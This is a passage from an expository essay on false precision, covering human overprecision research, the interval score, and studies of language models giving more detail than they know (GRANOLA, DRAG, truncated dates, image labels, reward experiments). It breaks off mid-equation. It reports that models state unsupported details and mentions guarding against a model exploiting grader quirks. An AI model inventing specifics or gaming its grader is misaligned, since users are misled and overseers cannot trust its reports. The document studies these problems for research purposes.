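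Evidence for overprecision usually comes from asking people for ranges that they are, say, 95 per cent sure contain the answer. Yaniv and Foster asked 43 people for such ranges in their 1997 paper, and only 43 per cent of the ranges contained the answer. The typical respondent would have had to make every range 17 times as wide to reach 95 per cent. Experts do little better. In a study that Yaniv and Foster cite, business managers gave 90 per cent ranges for questions about their own industries, and between 38 and 58 per cent of those ranges contained the correct value.

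Yaniv and Foster doubt that all of this is misplaced confidence. A range 17 times as wide would often be useless, and people may refuse to give one for the same reason they avoid saying "between 1880 and 1970". In another of their studies, 44 students answered as if a friend had asked in conversation, with no required level of confidence. Their ranges were about as wide as those of people told to be 95 per cent sure, which suggests that the instruction had little effect and that those people were giving the kind of range they would give in conversation.

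But the wish to be useful can't fully explain overprecision. *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* measured it without asking people for ranges. When guessing too high is penalized more than guessing too low, people who are unsure should lower their estimates, and the less sure they are, the more they should lower them. Participants adjusted their estimates too little given how much they actually knew. Embarrassment about giving a vague answer can't explain this, because they never had to state a range.

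Goldsmith and colleagues also found a bias that affects how much detail people choose to give. Among answers that students rated equally likely to be correct, the wide ones were correct about 26 percentage points more often than the narrow ones. The students apparently based their ratings on how well they knew the subject and paid too little attention to how precise each answer was.

False precision in a language model could likewise have either cause. A model may give an exact date that it has only a 15 per cent chance of getting right because the grader rewards exact dates, or because its estimate of its own chances is too high. Changing the reward fixes only the first cause, because a model that wrongly puts its chance at 90 per cent would still give the exact date under a well-designed score.

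### Is detail a sign of knowledge?

Some detail does reflect knowledge. *Forecast Uncertainty and Forecast Precision* cites earlier research which found that financial analysts who give round earnings forecasts tend to show signs of being less informed and making less effort than those who give precise ones.

Whether narrower ranges are more often correct depends on whether one compares people or questions. *Inferring accuracy for judges and items* (1997) found that people who gave narrower ranges were right less often, while questions that drew narrower ranges were answered correctly more often. Most people know roughly when the Second World War ended, so their ranges for that question are narrow and usually correct. Someone who gives narrow ranges for every question may simply be bolder than other people.

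A reader who uses detail to judge accuracy should therefore compare one speaker's answers to different questions rather than different speakers' answers to the same question. If language models follow the same pattern, a full date from a model that often gives only the year is better evidence than a full date from a model that always gives full dates.

### A score that makes the honest range best

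Forecasters call a forecast sharp if it is narrow. Gneiting and colleagues argue that a forecaster should maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means being as specific as possible while still being right as often as claimed. Calibration alone is not enough. Someone asked for 95 per cent ranges could be perfectly calibrated, yet provide no useful information, by answering "zero to one billion" to 95 per cent of the questions and giving an obviously wrong range for the rest.

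The principle gives no way to choose between two badly calibrated forecasters. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Measuring Informativeness Gap of (Mis)Calibrated Predictors*, compare forecasters by their value to someone making a decision. Their measure is the largest payoff advantage, on a common scale, that one forecaster offers over the other in any decision problem. It applies whether or not the forecasters are calibrated, but a forecaster with a large advantage in one decision problem may not be better in others.

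Ranges are hard to reward for the same reason as coarser answers. As a reader's comment on the online essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated* points out, paying for accuracy makes them too wide, and paying too much for narrowness makes them too narrow. The interval score solves this by fixing the exchange rate between width and error. For a range from l to u and a true value x, the score is

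- u − l if x is inside the range,
- u − l + (2/α) × (the distance from x to the nearest end of the range) if x is outside.

A lower score is better. The asker sets α, the share of ranges that may miss. For 80 per cent ranges, α is 0.2, and each unit a range misses by adds 10 to the score. If a forecaster says a river is 410 to 490 km long and it is 495 km long, the score is the width of the range, 80, plus 10 × 5, which makes 130.

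Suppose the forecaster thinks that every length from 400 to 500 km is equally likely and that no other length is possible. The honest 80 per cent range leaves out a 10 per cent chance at each end, so it runs from 410 to 490 km. The table compares this range with other answers under three scoring rules. The strict rule accepts only a single figure within 5 km of the truth.

| Answer | 1 point if the range contains the truth | Strict rule | Average interval score (lower is better) |
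|---|---|---|---|
| 400–500 km | 1.00 | 0 | 100 |
| 410–490 km | 0.80 | 0 | 90 |
| 425–475 km | 0.50 | 0 | 112.5 |
| 450 km | 0 | 0.10 | 250 |

Of the three rules, only the interval score rewards forecasters for giving the range they actually believe. The hit-or-miss rule gives its best score to the widest range, while forecasters do best under the strict rule by giving a single figure, even though it is wrong nine times in ten.

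Moving the upper end of the range up by 1 km always adds 1 to the width, and it saves 10 whenever the river is longer than the new limit. The change is worth making as long as the chance of that is greater than 1 in 10. The same holds at the lower end, so the forecaster does best by leaving a 10 per cent chance outside each end. This is true even if some lengths are more likely than others.

The score depends on the scale. An error of 10 km is serious for a short river but trivial for the Nile. In an online comment that draws on work by Lambert and Shoham, Riley notes that one can replace the numbers with their logarithms or any other increasing function. With logarithms, the score depends on the ratio between the estimate and the truth instead of the difference, and the honest range is still best.

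### Scoring "1958" as a range

A year is a range of days, so the interval score can also grade dates. Take the model with a 15 per cent chance of getting someone's birthday right and a 90 per cent chance of getting the year right. Suppose its guess at the day is off by 100 days on average when only the year is right. In the remaining 10 per cent of cases, the person was born in 1957 or 1959, the guessed day is off by 400 days on average, and the true date is 200 days outside the guessed year, 1958.

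If the asker wants 90 per cent ranges, each day outside the range costs 20. The average scores are as follows:

| Answer | Width in days | Average penalty | Total (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "22 March 1958" | 0 | 20 × (0.75 × 100 + 0.10 × 400) = 2,300 | 2,300 |
| "1958" | 364 | 20 × 0.10 × 200 = 400 | 764 |
| "1957 to 1959" | 1,094 | 0 | 1,094 |

The year is the best of the three, although it earned nothing under Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets.

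However, the score has no obvious value for "I don't know". One option is to treat an abstention as a very wide range, such as the whole twentieth century, which would score about 36,500. Someone has to choose that range, as with the starting range in Ellinger and Groh's measure. A narrower range makes abstaining more attractive.

### When fine detail is worth keeping

A score can also show whether detail is worth keeping. In a 2018 study of geopolitical forecasts, Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasters' numerical probabilities to a few broad levels, like those that words such as "likely" express, and the forecasts became less accurate. Rounding would not have done consistent harm if the finer distinctions had been noise, so the extra detail contained real information, even in a field where exact probabilities can look like false precision.

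How much accuracy a forecaster loses by rounding a probability depends on the number. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy for probabilities, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the average score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², and lower is better. Rounding 57 per cent to 60 per cent raises the average score from 0.2451 to 0.2460, which hardly matters, but rounding 97 per cent to 90 per cent raises it from 0.0291 to 0.0340, or by 17 per cent.

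The same kind of test works for dates. If a model knows only the year and picks the month and day at random, about 1 in 365 of its dates with the right year should be fully correct. A much higher share would mean that the model knows something about the day. Most of its full dates could still be wrong, though, so passing the test doesn't mean the model should state a day.

### From ranges to words

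Most of these experiments used numbers because researchers can measure the width of a range. Goldsmith and colleagues assume for now that people choose between "red" and "reddish" in much the same way, but say this still needs testing.

Some evidence suggests that the preference for detail extends to answers in words. In 1993 research that Yaniv and Foster describe, Bar-Hillel and Neter gave people a description of a person and asked them to predict the person's category. People often chose a narrow category, such as the physics department, over a broader one that included it, such as the natural sciences. The broader category was always at least as likely to be correct, and in one of the studies it would also have paid better on average.

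In practice, numerical answers differ less from verbal ones than they seem to. When Goldsmith and colleagues asked five people to think aloud as they answered, the participants used round units such as decades and five-year spans, and phrases such as "in the early 1900s". People therefore choose from a few familiar levels of detail even when any range is possible, much as a speaker chooses between naming a town, a county or a country.

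The interval score does not carry over as easily, because it relies on distance. A wrong date or town can be close to the right one or far from it, but there is no natural distance between two authors or two record labels. A grader could apply a fixed penalty to every wrong answer, but giving an honest range would then no longer be the best strategy.

In the river example, each kilometre cut from the range improves the score by 1 point but raises the chance of a miss by 1 percentage point. With a fixed penalty of 150, that extra risk worsens the score by 1.5 points on average, so the forecaster should give the full range of 400 to 500 km. With a penalty of 50, it worsens the score by only 0.5 points, so a single figure is best. No fixed penalty makes 410 to 490 km better than both. Any score for answers in words that combines credit for detail with a fixed penalty for errors has the same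 drawback. It can make the year the best answer for a particular model and question, but it can't guarantee that the best answer always has, say, a 90 per cent chance of being right.

Lists of alternatives are easier to score, because a grader can count the alternatives instead of measuring the width of a range. *Regulation of Memory Accuracy with Multiple Answers* (Luna, Higham and Martin-Luengo, 2011) calls giving several alternatives the "plurality option" and treats it as closely related to choosing a wider range. Suppose a grader gives 1 point if a list contains the right answer and deducts 0.1 for each name on it. A model then gets the highest expected score by listing every name it gives more than a 10 per cent chance of being right. If it gives York a 50 per cent chance, Bath 30 per cent and no other city more than 5 per cent, its best answer is "York or Bath", which has an expected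 score of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for "York" alone.

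## Evidence that models give more detail than they know

Evidence of false precision is stronger when a model's details are often wrong and a less specific answer from the same model would usually have been right. A wrong date of birth is not enough by itself. ChatGPT's three dates for Mark Bils fit this pattern, but they are a single chosen example. Researchers have since looked for the same pattern in thousands of answers.

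### The GRANOLA questions

Yona and colleagues built their dataset from EntityQuestions, a collection of questions made from Wikidata facts using templates such as "Where was [X] born?" They dropped templates whose answers were already broad, such as the continent a country is in, and kept only questions with one stored answer. For each question, they looked up Wikidata's short descriptions of the subject and the answer. PaLM 2-L then used these descriptions to write a list of correct answers from finest to coarsest. About 30 per cent of the names matched several Wikidata entries, so the researchers took the lowest-numbered entry and later removed questions whose descriptions didn't fit.

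This left 12,452 questions of 16 kinds, with an average of 2.9 answers each. In a hand check of 124 questions and their 358 answers, every generated answer was factually correct, so the trivial and misordered answers described earlier were true. Although the study's leading example is Bils's birthday, none of the 16 kinds of question that Ellinger and Groh list has a date as its answer. The results are about places, people and organisations.

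Yona and colleagues tested two sizes of PaLM 2, M and L, without access to a search engine. Accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by only about 5 points under ordinary decoding, where the model always continues with the most probable word. The gain may have been small because the models kept giving detailed answers when they were unsure, or because they had no coarser knowledge to offer.

### What several answers have in common

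To find out which, Yona and colleagues devised an algorithm called DRAG (Decoding with Response Aggregation). It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A language model reads all the responses and returns the most specific answer that is consistent with every one of them.
3. If the responses have nothing meaningful in common, it returns "IDK", for "I don't know".

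For Bils, the three dates become "1958". In the instructions' example, the responses to a birthplace question are Hamburg, Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin, and the right result is "Germany". A majority vote would return "Hamburg". Taking more samples or allowing more randomness makes the responses more varied and the final answer coarser.

With DRAG, accepting coarser answers raised accuracy by nearly 20 points. This figure compares two ways of grading the same answers, not DRAG with ordinary decoding. The approximate results for PaLM 2-M show the difference. The last column is what remains after subtracting the others.

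| Method | Wrong | Abstained | Correct but coarser | Correct in full detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 50% | 0% | 5% | 45% |
| Prompts that allow "IDK" | 35–37% | 20% | 5% | 38–40% |
| DRAG | 35–37% | 7% | 20% | 36–38% |

The three methods gave an answer that was correct at some level for about 50, 55 and 61 per cent of the questions each attempted. DRAG avoided about as many errors as the prompts that allowed abstention, but it declined far fewer questions. However, fully detailed correct answers fell from about 45 to 37 per cent. DRAG removes a detail if the model gets it right in most samples but not all.

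Telling PaLM 2 to match its level of detail to its uncertainty produced a similar gain, close to 20 points. The models could therefore give correct but less specific answers when asked, but rarely did so otherwise.

### Little-known subjects

Yona and colleagues also sorted the questions by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. When PaLM 2-L used DRAG, its accuracy under strict grading fell steeply as the subjects became more obscure, but it levelled off when coarser answers counted. With ordinary decoding, accuracy did not level off. They conclude that models know something about rare subjects, but in less detail.

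Part of the effect may have other causes. A name can suggest a country equally well whether its owner is famous or obscure, so a model that guesses from names would also stay accurate on coarse answers about obscure subjects. The accuracy figures also exclude abstentions, so if DRAG abstained more often on obscure subjects, the questions it answered may have been easier.

### Dates cut to the year

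A simpler test uses only the answers that a model has already given. Ellinger and Groh took questions about the births and deaths of 1,640 people from Wikipedia's list of its most important biographies, and set aside a tenth of the people for testing. A program then cut each date in the models' answers to the year. For three of the four models, this was the level that gave the best balance of truth and information:

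| Model | Accuracy as answered | Accuracy after cutting to the year |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 83.3% |

Between 23 and 36 per cent of the answers therefore gave the correct year in a date that the grader had marked wrong. Luck can't explain this, because even someone who knew the right half-century would guess the year only once in 50 tries.

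The gain overstates how often the models got a known date wrong. The grader rejects any answer more detailed than Wikidata's date, because it can't check the extra detail. If Wikidata has only a year for a medieval ruler, a full date counts as wrong but becomes right when cut to the year. The model may have invented the day or learned a real date that Wikidata lacks.

The result for places was similar but weaker. Shortening answers to just the country raised accuracy by 20 to 28 points for the three smaller models, but countries are easier to guess than years. For Gemma, leaving places uncut gave the best balance, since about 59 per cent of its answers were already right.

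### Does agreement show knowledge?

Ellinger and Groh also sampled 20 replies to each question and looked for the most detailed value that at least 16 of them supported. The table shows how often that value was a day, a month, a year or something coarser. It covers the date questions in their training data on which the replies agreed at some level of detail.

| Model | Day | Month | Year | Decade or century |
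|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 5% | 5% | 34% | 56% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 30% | 14% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 7% | 32% | 5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 59% | 12% | 25% | 4% |

Agreement among a model's samples does not always show what the model knows. It did for the film director David Lean. Gemma's ordinary answer was that he died on 20 April 1991, and all 20 samples agreed on April 1991. He died on 16 April, so the month and year were right but the day was wrong. However, all 20 samples also agreed that Jomo Kenyatta, Kenya's first president, died in Nairobi, when he died in Mombasa.

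Ellinger and Groh picked these cases as illustrations, but their scores suggest that samples often agree on wrong values. On the scale that rewards information and deducts a point for each error, the dates on which Gemma's samples agreed scored 26 out of 100. Dates that detailed would have scored about 80 if all had been correct, which implies that the grader marked roughly three in ten wrong, including some that were merely more detailed than Wikidata's. Requiring all 20 samples to agree raised the score to 36, so agreement is associated with correctness, but only weakly.

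Samples can also agree because the model makes the same good guess each time, such as "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name. Yona and colleagues accept that a fair measure of knowledge would have to separate such guesses from facts the model has learned. One could estimate how often guessing produces agreement by asking the same questions about invented people with similar names.

Disagreement among samples is easier to interpret. If 20 samples give 15 different days in the same year, the model has no settled belief about the day, so naming one is false precision whether the model learned the year or guessed it. The evidence that models add unsupported detail is therefore stronger than the evidence that they know the less specific fact.

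### The level of detail of wrong answers

Ellinger and colleagues used Granuscore to compare the detail of right and wrong answers. They put 16,689 questions from four sets (FACTS Parametric, SimpleQA, SQuAD and TruthfulQA) to five open-weight models. They ran one of these with and without step-by-step reasoning and counted it twice, which makes six. GPT-4.1 nano graded the responses with SimpleQA's instructions. The average scores were as follows, with higher numbers for coarser text:

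| | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 70.1 | 65.4 | 67.2 |
| Reference answer | 59.4 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Model's response | 69.6 | 66.0 | 72.5 |

Wrong responses were 3.6 points more detailed than correct ones. Ellinger and colleagues infer that when models are unsure, they often stay at the level of detail the question implies instead of giving a broader answer.

This is harder to accept given that the reference answers were also more detailed, by 13.6 points, for the questions that models got wrong. Wrong responses were 20.2 points less detailed than the reference, while correct ones were only 10.2 points less detailed. The models may have failed more often on questions about finer details. Accuracy was lowest on the question sets with the most detailed references, and ranged from 5 per cent on FACTS Parametric to 43 per cent on TruthfulQA.

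The grading may also widen the gap, since SimpleQA's instructions give no credit for a true but less specific answer. Granuscore is also a rough measure, so the comparison is consistent with models giving over-specific answers but adds little to the evidence from dates.

### More capable models

Most of the models in these tests are small or old. Goren and colleagues included a stronger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in a study of biographies and other long texts. Each model rated its confidence in every claim it had written. The researchers then either deleted the doubtful claims or replaced them with less specific ones.

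For the same amount of remaining information, replacement left fewer errors than deletion with all five models. Averaged over different amounts of remaining information, the error rate with replacement was 36 per cent lower for GPT-5.2's biographies and 11 per cent lower for its answers on a wider range of subjects. GPT-5.2 had therefore written details that it rated as doubtful when it could have made broader claims that were more often true.

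Other researchers have asked models for numerical ranges, which leaves the level of detail to the model. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, 400 questions about health, personality and jobs. They requested ranges with a 95 per cent chance of containing the true value. Between 9 and 44 per cent of the ranges contained it, depending on the model and its settings. The share was 42.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 20 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 9.5 per cent for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Longer reasoning made the ranges wider but not reliably more accurate.

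The best of these results is about the same as the 43 per cent that people achieved in Yaniv and Foster's 1997 study, though on different questions. Some of the misses may come from unclear wording. One question asks what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", and a model that uses a different cutoff from the survey will miss however well it judges its own uncertainty. The test shows that the problem was still severe in leading models at the start of 2026, but stronger models have appeared since, so it doesn't show how large the problem is now.

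An earlier experiment on smaller models gives a clue to where the missing doubt goes. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, used estimation questions from school science contests, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answers are powers of ten. They asked GPT-4o mini for ranges at several levels of certainty, and also calculated ranges from the probabilities that the model assigned to each possible answer:

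| Certainty requested | Stated ranges that contained the answer | Calculated ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

Asking for more certainty hardly changed how often the stated ranges were right. Ranges calculated from the model's probabilities did much better, so those probabilities reflected doubt that the stated ranges left out. This is close to a direct observation of a model stating more precision than its own estimates support. But Epstein and colleagues could make the comparison for only one model, because the other companies did not release enough of the probabilities.

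### Image labels that are too general

Models that classify images often make the opposite mistake and answer too broadly. Angheben and colleagues asked Qwen2.5VL-7B to classify the main object in photographs of cars and aircraft. The reference labels were as detailed as a car's make, model and year. A language-model judge rated about 75 per cent of the answers "generic", meaning true but far too broad. For three other models, the share ranged from 55 to 75 per cent. Qwen2.5VL-7B's share was 39 per cent on easier pictures of flowers, food and pets.

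The table shows what happened on the car and aircraft pictures when the prompt added "Be specific", and when Angheben and colleagues took the best of 64 answers to each picture:

| Answer | Ordinary prompt | "Be specific" | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As specific as the label, or more so | 4.0% | 12.8% | 32.5% |
| Slightly too broad | 12.8% | 29.3% | 42.6% |
| Generic | 74.5% | 45.6% | 24.6% |
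| Abstention | 0.6% | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| Wrong | 8.1% | 11.0% | 0.2% |

Angheben and colleagues take the last column as a sign that the model has detailed knowledge it usually doesn't express. But they used the true label to pick the best answer, so lucky guesses count. A model with a 1-in-50 chance of naming the right car on each try has a 73 per cent chance of naming it at least once in 64 tries.

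The effect of "Be specific" is better evidence, because it involves no such selection. Generic answers fell by 29 percentage points, while correct answers with more detail rose by 25 points and wrong answers by only 3. So for many pictures, the model could have given a more detailed answer and been right.

Other models do lack the knowledge. *Finer* (2024) asked for labels at three levels of detail. LLaVA-1.5 (13B), an older open model, got 96.9 per cent of the broadest labels right, 40.6 per cent of the middle ones and 1.6 per cent of the finest. A model like that is right to say "bird" instead of guessing the species.

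The training data may explain the contrast with text. Models learn from biographies to give full dates, but captions are more likely to say "dog" than "samoyed". Angheben and colleagues suggest this explanation for the image labels. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2023) found that captions used very broad and very fine names less often than those in between, which would favour "dog" over both "animal" and "samoyed".

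The questions also differ in how clearly they indicate the detail wanted. "When was Mark Bils born?" calls for a date, but a request to classify the main object in a picture gives no hint that the asker wants a car's model year. Even a person who recognised the car's model might well answer "a car" too.

Both explanations imply that a model's usual level of detail is partly a habit that instructions can change in either direction. In support of this, PaLM 2 gave coarser answers when told to, and Qwen2.5VL-7B gave finer ones. But instructions don't always have much effect. When Ellinger and Groh told their four models to give a broader answer if they were unsure of the details, accuracy on dates rose by 7 points for Gemma and by about 1 point or less for the other three.

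## Whether strict rewards cause the errors

A model can pick up false precision from its training text, so finding it in the answers doesn't show that strict rewards caused it. To isolate the effect of a strict reward, researchers have to train copies of one model with different rewards and compare them. Such experiments can test four separate claims:

1. Strict rewards make answers finer.
2. They make more answers wrong.
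3. The effect carries over to subjects that the training didn't cover.
4. They make models more confident than they should be.

The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because a model that knows more than it usually says can add detail and still be right. An experiment on image labels provides evidence on the first three claims. An experiment on patents compares strict and partial credit in text, but it measures only accuracy. The evidence for the fourth claim comes from models that state their confidence as a number.

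### Training on birds, testing on other pictures

Angheben and colleagues started with Qwen2.5VL-7B, which tends to label pictures too broadly, and trained it on 3,000 pictures of birds labelled by species. The model made ten attempts at each picture, and a language model sorted every attempt into one of six categories:

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | a subtype of the label | "samoyed" for "dog" |
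| Specific | the label or a synonym | "Panthera leo" for "lion" |
| Less specific | a closely related broader category | "warbler" for "golden-winged warbler" |
| Generic | a much broader category | "dog" for "samoyed" |
| Abstention | a refusal to answer | "I don't know" |
| Wrong | a false answer, or several options at once | "cat" for "dog" |

The strict reward was 1 for the first two categories and 0 for the other four. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the ten attempts with each other and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

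The tests used other subjects, with flowers, food and pets in the "fine-grained" sets and cars and aircraft in the "very fine-grained" sets. A language model from a different family graded the tests, so the trained model couldn't do well just by exploiting quirks of the first grader. The table gives the main results as percentages of answers. The last row is for the reward that Angheben and colleagues designed, which is explained below.

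| Version of the model | Fine: specific | Fine: generic | Fine: wrong | Very fine: specific | Very fine: generic | Very fine: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.1 | 39.4 | 15.4 | 3.9 | 74.5 | 8.1 |
| Told to "be specific" | 49.1 | 22.4 | 16.8 | 12.5 | 45.6 | 11.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 14.3 |
| Strict reward | 52.2 | 16.2 | 21.5 | 24.7 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
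| Dynamic reward | 63.4 | 10.7 | 15.2 | 25.2 | 5.1 | 14.5 |

With the strict reward, the model's answers became more specific and were wrong more often on subjects that the training never covered. So the first three claims hold for this model on average.

More errors don't necessarily make a model worse. On cars and aircraft, the share of answers that were at worst slightly too broad rose from 17 to 80 per cent, while wrong answers rose by less than 9 points. Many users would accept that trade-off. The strictly trained model also beat the original on both groups of sets on Angheben and colleagues' score, which combines correctness with specificity.

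Other ways of pushing for detail also increased errors. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate worked answers that ended in the right species. It used no reward, yet errors rose to 19.3 and 14.3 per cent. Angheben and colleagues also tried instructing the model, without any training, to always give the most fine-grained label and never abstain. This produced 23.6 and 16.8 per cent wrong answers, close to the strict reward's 21.5 and 16.7. The errors may therefore come from demanding fine labels by any method.

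### Errors rose on some subjects and fell on others

The averages combine very different results. The supplement to the paper gives them by subject, including birds that the model had not seen in training:

| Subject | Specific: original | Specific: strict reward | Wrong: original | Wrong: strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 23.0% | 92.7% | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| Flowers | 47.2% | 70.3% | 12.7% | 12.4% |
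| Food | 32.0% | 52.0% | 13.2% | 28.6% |
| Pets | 35.1% | 34.7% | 20.4% | 23.8% |
| Cars | 1.3% | 3.5% | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| Aircraft | 6.6% | 45.9% | 6.7% | 25.0% |

On birds, the strict reward made answers much more specific and nearly halved the errors, because the model learned to recognise the species. On flowers, it added detail without adding errors. On food and aircraft, the model gave many more specific names but also many more false ones. On pets, errors rose slightly but specific answers did not, so extra detail can't explain the rise in errors.

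The result for cars is evidence against a simple version of the argument. The labels include the year of manufacture, which a model trained to supply every detail might invent. Instead, 83 per cent of the strictly trained model's answers were slightly too broad, up from 20 per cent, probably because they left out the year. The model had learned to name a narrower type of car without learning to guess the rest of the label. But it was trained on species names, which contain nothing like a year, so its training never rewarded that kind of guess, as training on questions about dates of birth would.

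A model trained with a more lenient reward can also give unsupported detail when tested on a new subject. When Angheben and colleagues trained the model on pets with their dynamic reward and tested it on birds, 36.7 per cent of its answers were wrong, compared with 11.0 per cent for the original model. The share of specific answers rose from 23 to 53 per cent.

### What partial credit changed

To isolate the effect of the reward, Angheben and colleagues repeated the bird training with credit for more and more categories, and tested each version on flowers, food and pets:

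| Reward | Specific | Less specific | Generic | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: 1 for specific or finer | 52.2% | 5.0% | 16.2% | 21.5% |
| Also 0.75 for less specific | 62.6% | 5.6% | 10.4% | 16.4% |
| Also 0.5 for generic | 61.1% | 5.1% | 17.7% | 12.6% |
| Also 0.25 for abstaining | 63.9% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 16.5% |

They conclude that rewarding correct but less informative answers is important. The version with credit for both less specific and generic answers made the fewest errors, below even the original model's 15.4 per cent. But the first step doesn't fit the idea that partial credit works by letting a model give safer, less specific answers. That should have made specific answers rarer and less specific ones more common, but specific answers rose by 10 points and less specific ones hardly changed.

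A lack of feedback may explain part of this. When all ten attempts at a picture earn 0, GRPO has no differences in reward to compare, so the model learns nothing from that picture. Even with 64 attempts, the original model named the exact species in only 59 per cent of the bird pictures used for testing, so under the strict reward it must at first have learned nothing from many of the training pictures. Credit for "warbler" gives the model something to learn from in those cases. On this account, the strict reward did harm because the model earned it too rarely, rather than because it encouraged guessing.

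Sparse feedback isn't a complete explanation, however. The strictly trained model did as well as the one trained with the dynamic reward on new pictures of birds, and worse only on other subjects, so it had learned the training subject just as thoroughly.

The second step is closer to what the incentive argument predicts. Giving credit for generic answers raised their share by 7 points and reduced errors by 4, while specific answers fell only slightly. But the third step, which added credit for abstaining, reversed both changes, and the resulting model never abstained in the tests. If it rarely abstained during training either, the last two rewards were almost the same in practice, and the 4-point difference in errors is mostly due to chance. The paper gives a single result for each reward, with no measure of how much repeated runs would vary.

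The strict reward led to more errors than the dynamic one with all three training algorithms: 21.5 against 15.2 per cent with GRPO, 20.1 against 18.2 with Dr. GRPO, and 21.0 against 17.8 with DAPO. The DAPO result is the best evidence in the paper that strictness itself does some harm, because the two models' correct answers were equally specific, so the strict reward hadn't kept the model from learning detail. However, the difference in errors with DAPO is only about 3 points.

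### A standard set by the model's own best attempt

The dynamic reward, which Angheben and colleagues call SpeciaRL, sets a different standard for each picture. The grader sorts the ten attempts into categories, then gives 1 to every attempt that reaches the most informative category among them and 0 to the rest. If the best of ten attempts at a golden-winged warbler is "warbler", then "warbler" earns 1 and "bird" earns 0. If one attempt names the exact species, "warbler" earns 0 too. An answer more specific than the label doesn't raise the standard further, and a wrong answer always earns 0.

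The aim is to ask for as much detail as the model can supply and no more, but a lucky guess raises the standard for all the other attempts. Take the model with a 15 per cent chance of getting someone's birthday right and a 90 per cent chance of getting the year right. Suppose one attempt gives only the year, "1958", while the other nine guess days independently. If the year is right, each guess has a 1-in-6 chance of being the right day, and all nine miss about 19 per cent of the time. "1958" is rewarded only if the year is right and all nine miss, so it earns 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.17 on average, slightly more than the 0.15 for guessing a day. With one more attempt guessing a day, the guess would earn more than the year, so which answer the reward favours depends on how many attempts the developer chooses.

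Angheben and colleagues found more errors with 15 attempts per picture (19.0 per cent) than with ten (15.2 per cent). But generic answers also became more common, so extra guessing can't be the main reason.

### The closest experiments with text

Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2025), in *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification*, trained language models to classify patents, using two rewards that differed only in whether they gave credit for coarser levels of the classification. For example, subclass A01C, planting and sowing, belongs to class A01, agriculture, which belongs to section A, human necessities. The strict reward gave credit only for the right subclass. The other reward split the credit in proportion to the logarithm of the number of categories at each level, or about 0.16 for the section, 0.36 for the class and 0.48 for the subclass.

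Giving partial credit instead of the strict reward made almost no difference. Qwen-2.5-7B got 59.7 per cent of subclasses right with the strict reward and 59.9 per cent with partial credit. On European patents, which were not in the training data, the figures were 50.7 and 50.1 per cent. The differences were equally small for Llama-3.1-8B.

This doesn't refute the argument about false precision, because the models always had to name a subclass. They couldn't answer just "A01", even when they could identify the class but not the subclass. The experiment does show that a strict reward need not hurt accuracy. Feedback was probably not scarce, since Jiang and colleagues had already fine-tuned the models, and Qwen got 56.5 per cent of subclasses right before reinforcement learning began.

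The effect of partial credit on learning speed seems to depend on the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) found that a graded reward beat exact match and attributed the gain to more frequent feedback. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) warns that if a model is much more likely to produce partly correct answers than fully correct ones, rewarding the partly correct ones can leave it stuck producing them. In such cases, the model can learn faster if only fully correct answers are rewarded.

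In long answers, some rewards have reduced detail. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) compared two rewards for factual accuracy. A model trained with a continuous score drifted towards superficial, higher-level descriptions, while one trained with a yes-or-no reward made fewer errors and kept its detail. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) found that strictly rewarding source-supported claims made answers cautious and incomplete. Using lists of the facts each question called for preserved more of the requested content. A yes-or-no reward therefore does not necessarily encourage a model to invent details, and its effect depends on what a response must do to earn it.

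A direct test would train two copies of a language model on questions it could answer with either a day or a year, giving only one copy credit for a correct year. The patent experiment varies the credit but not the choice between specific and general answers, and the rewards for long answers differ in many ways besides how they treat coarser claims.

Comparisons of released models are weaker evidence. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models with and without training in step-by-step reasoning, and found that the trained models made more false statements on three tests. But several of the reasoning models had learned by imitating another model's worked answers, with no reinforcement learning of their own, so the reward can't be the direct cause in those pairs. Li and Ng also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 got right and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1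 got wrong, and found that most of the errors came from faulty reasoning steps.

They also describe how a binary reward can preserve an error that it didn't create. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every attempt earns 0, so the reward doesn't push it toward a different answer. A model that began training with a false birthday could keep it for this reason, even if guessing had never been rewarded.

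### Rewards and overconfidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested the fourth claim by training a model to give both an answer and its confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Their reward, called RLCR, is

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term subtracts the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward works out as

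p² − (q − p)².

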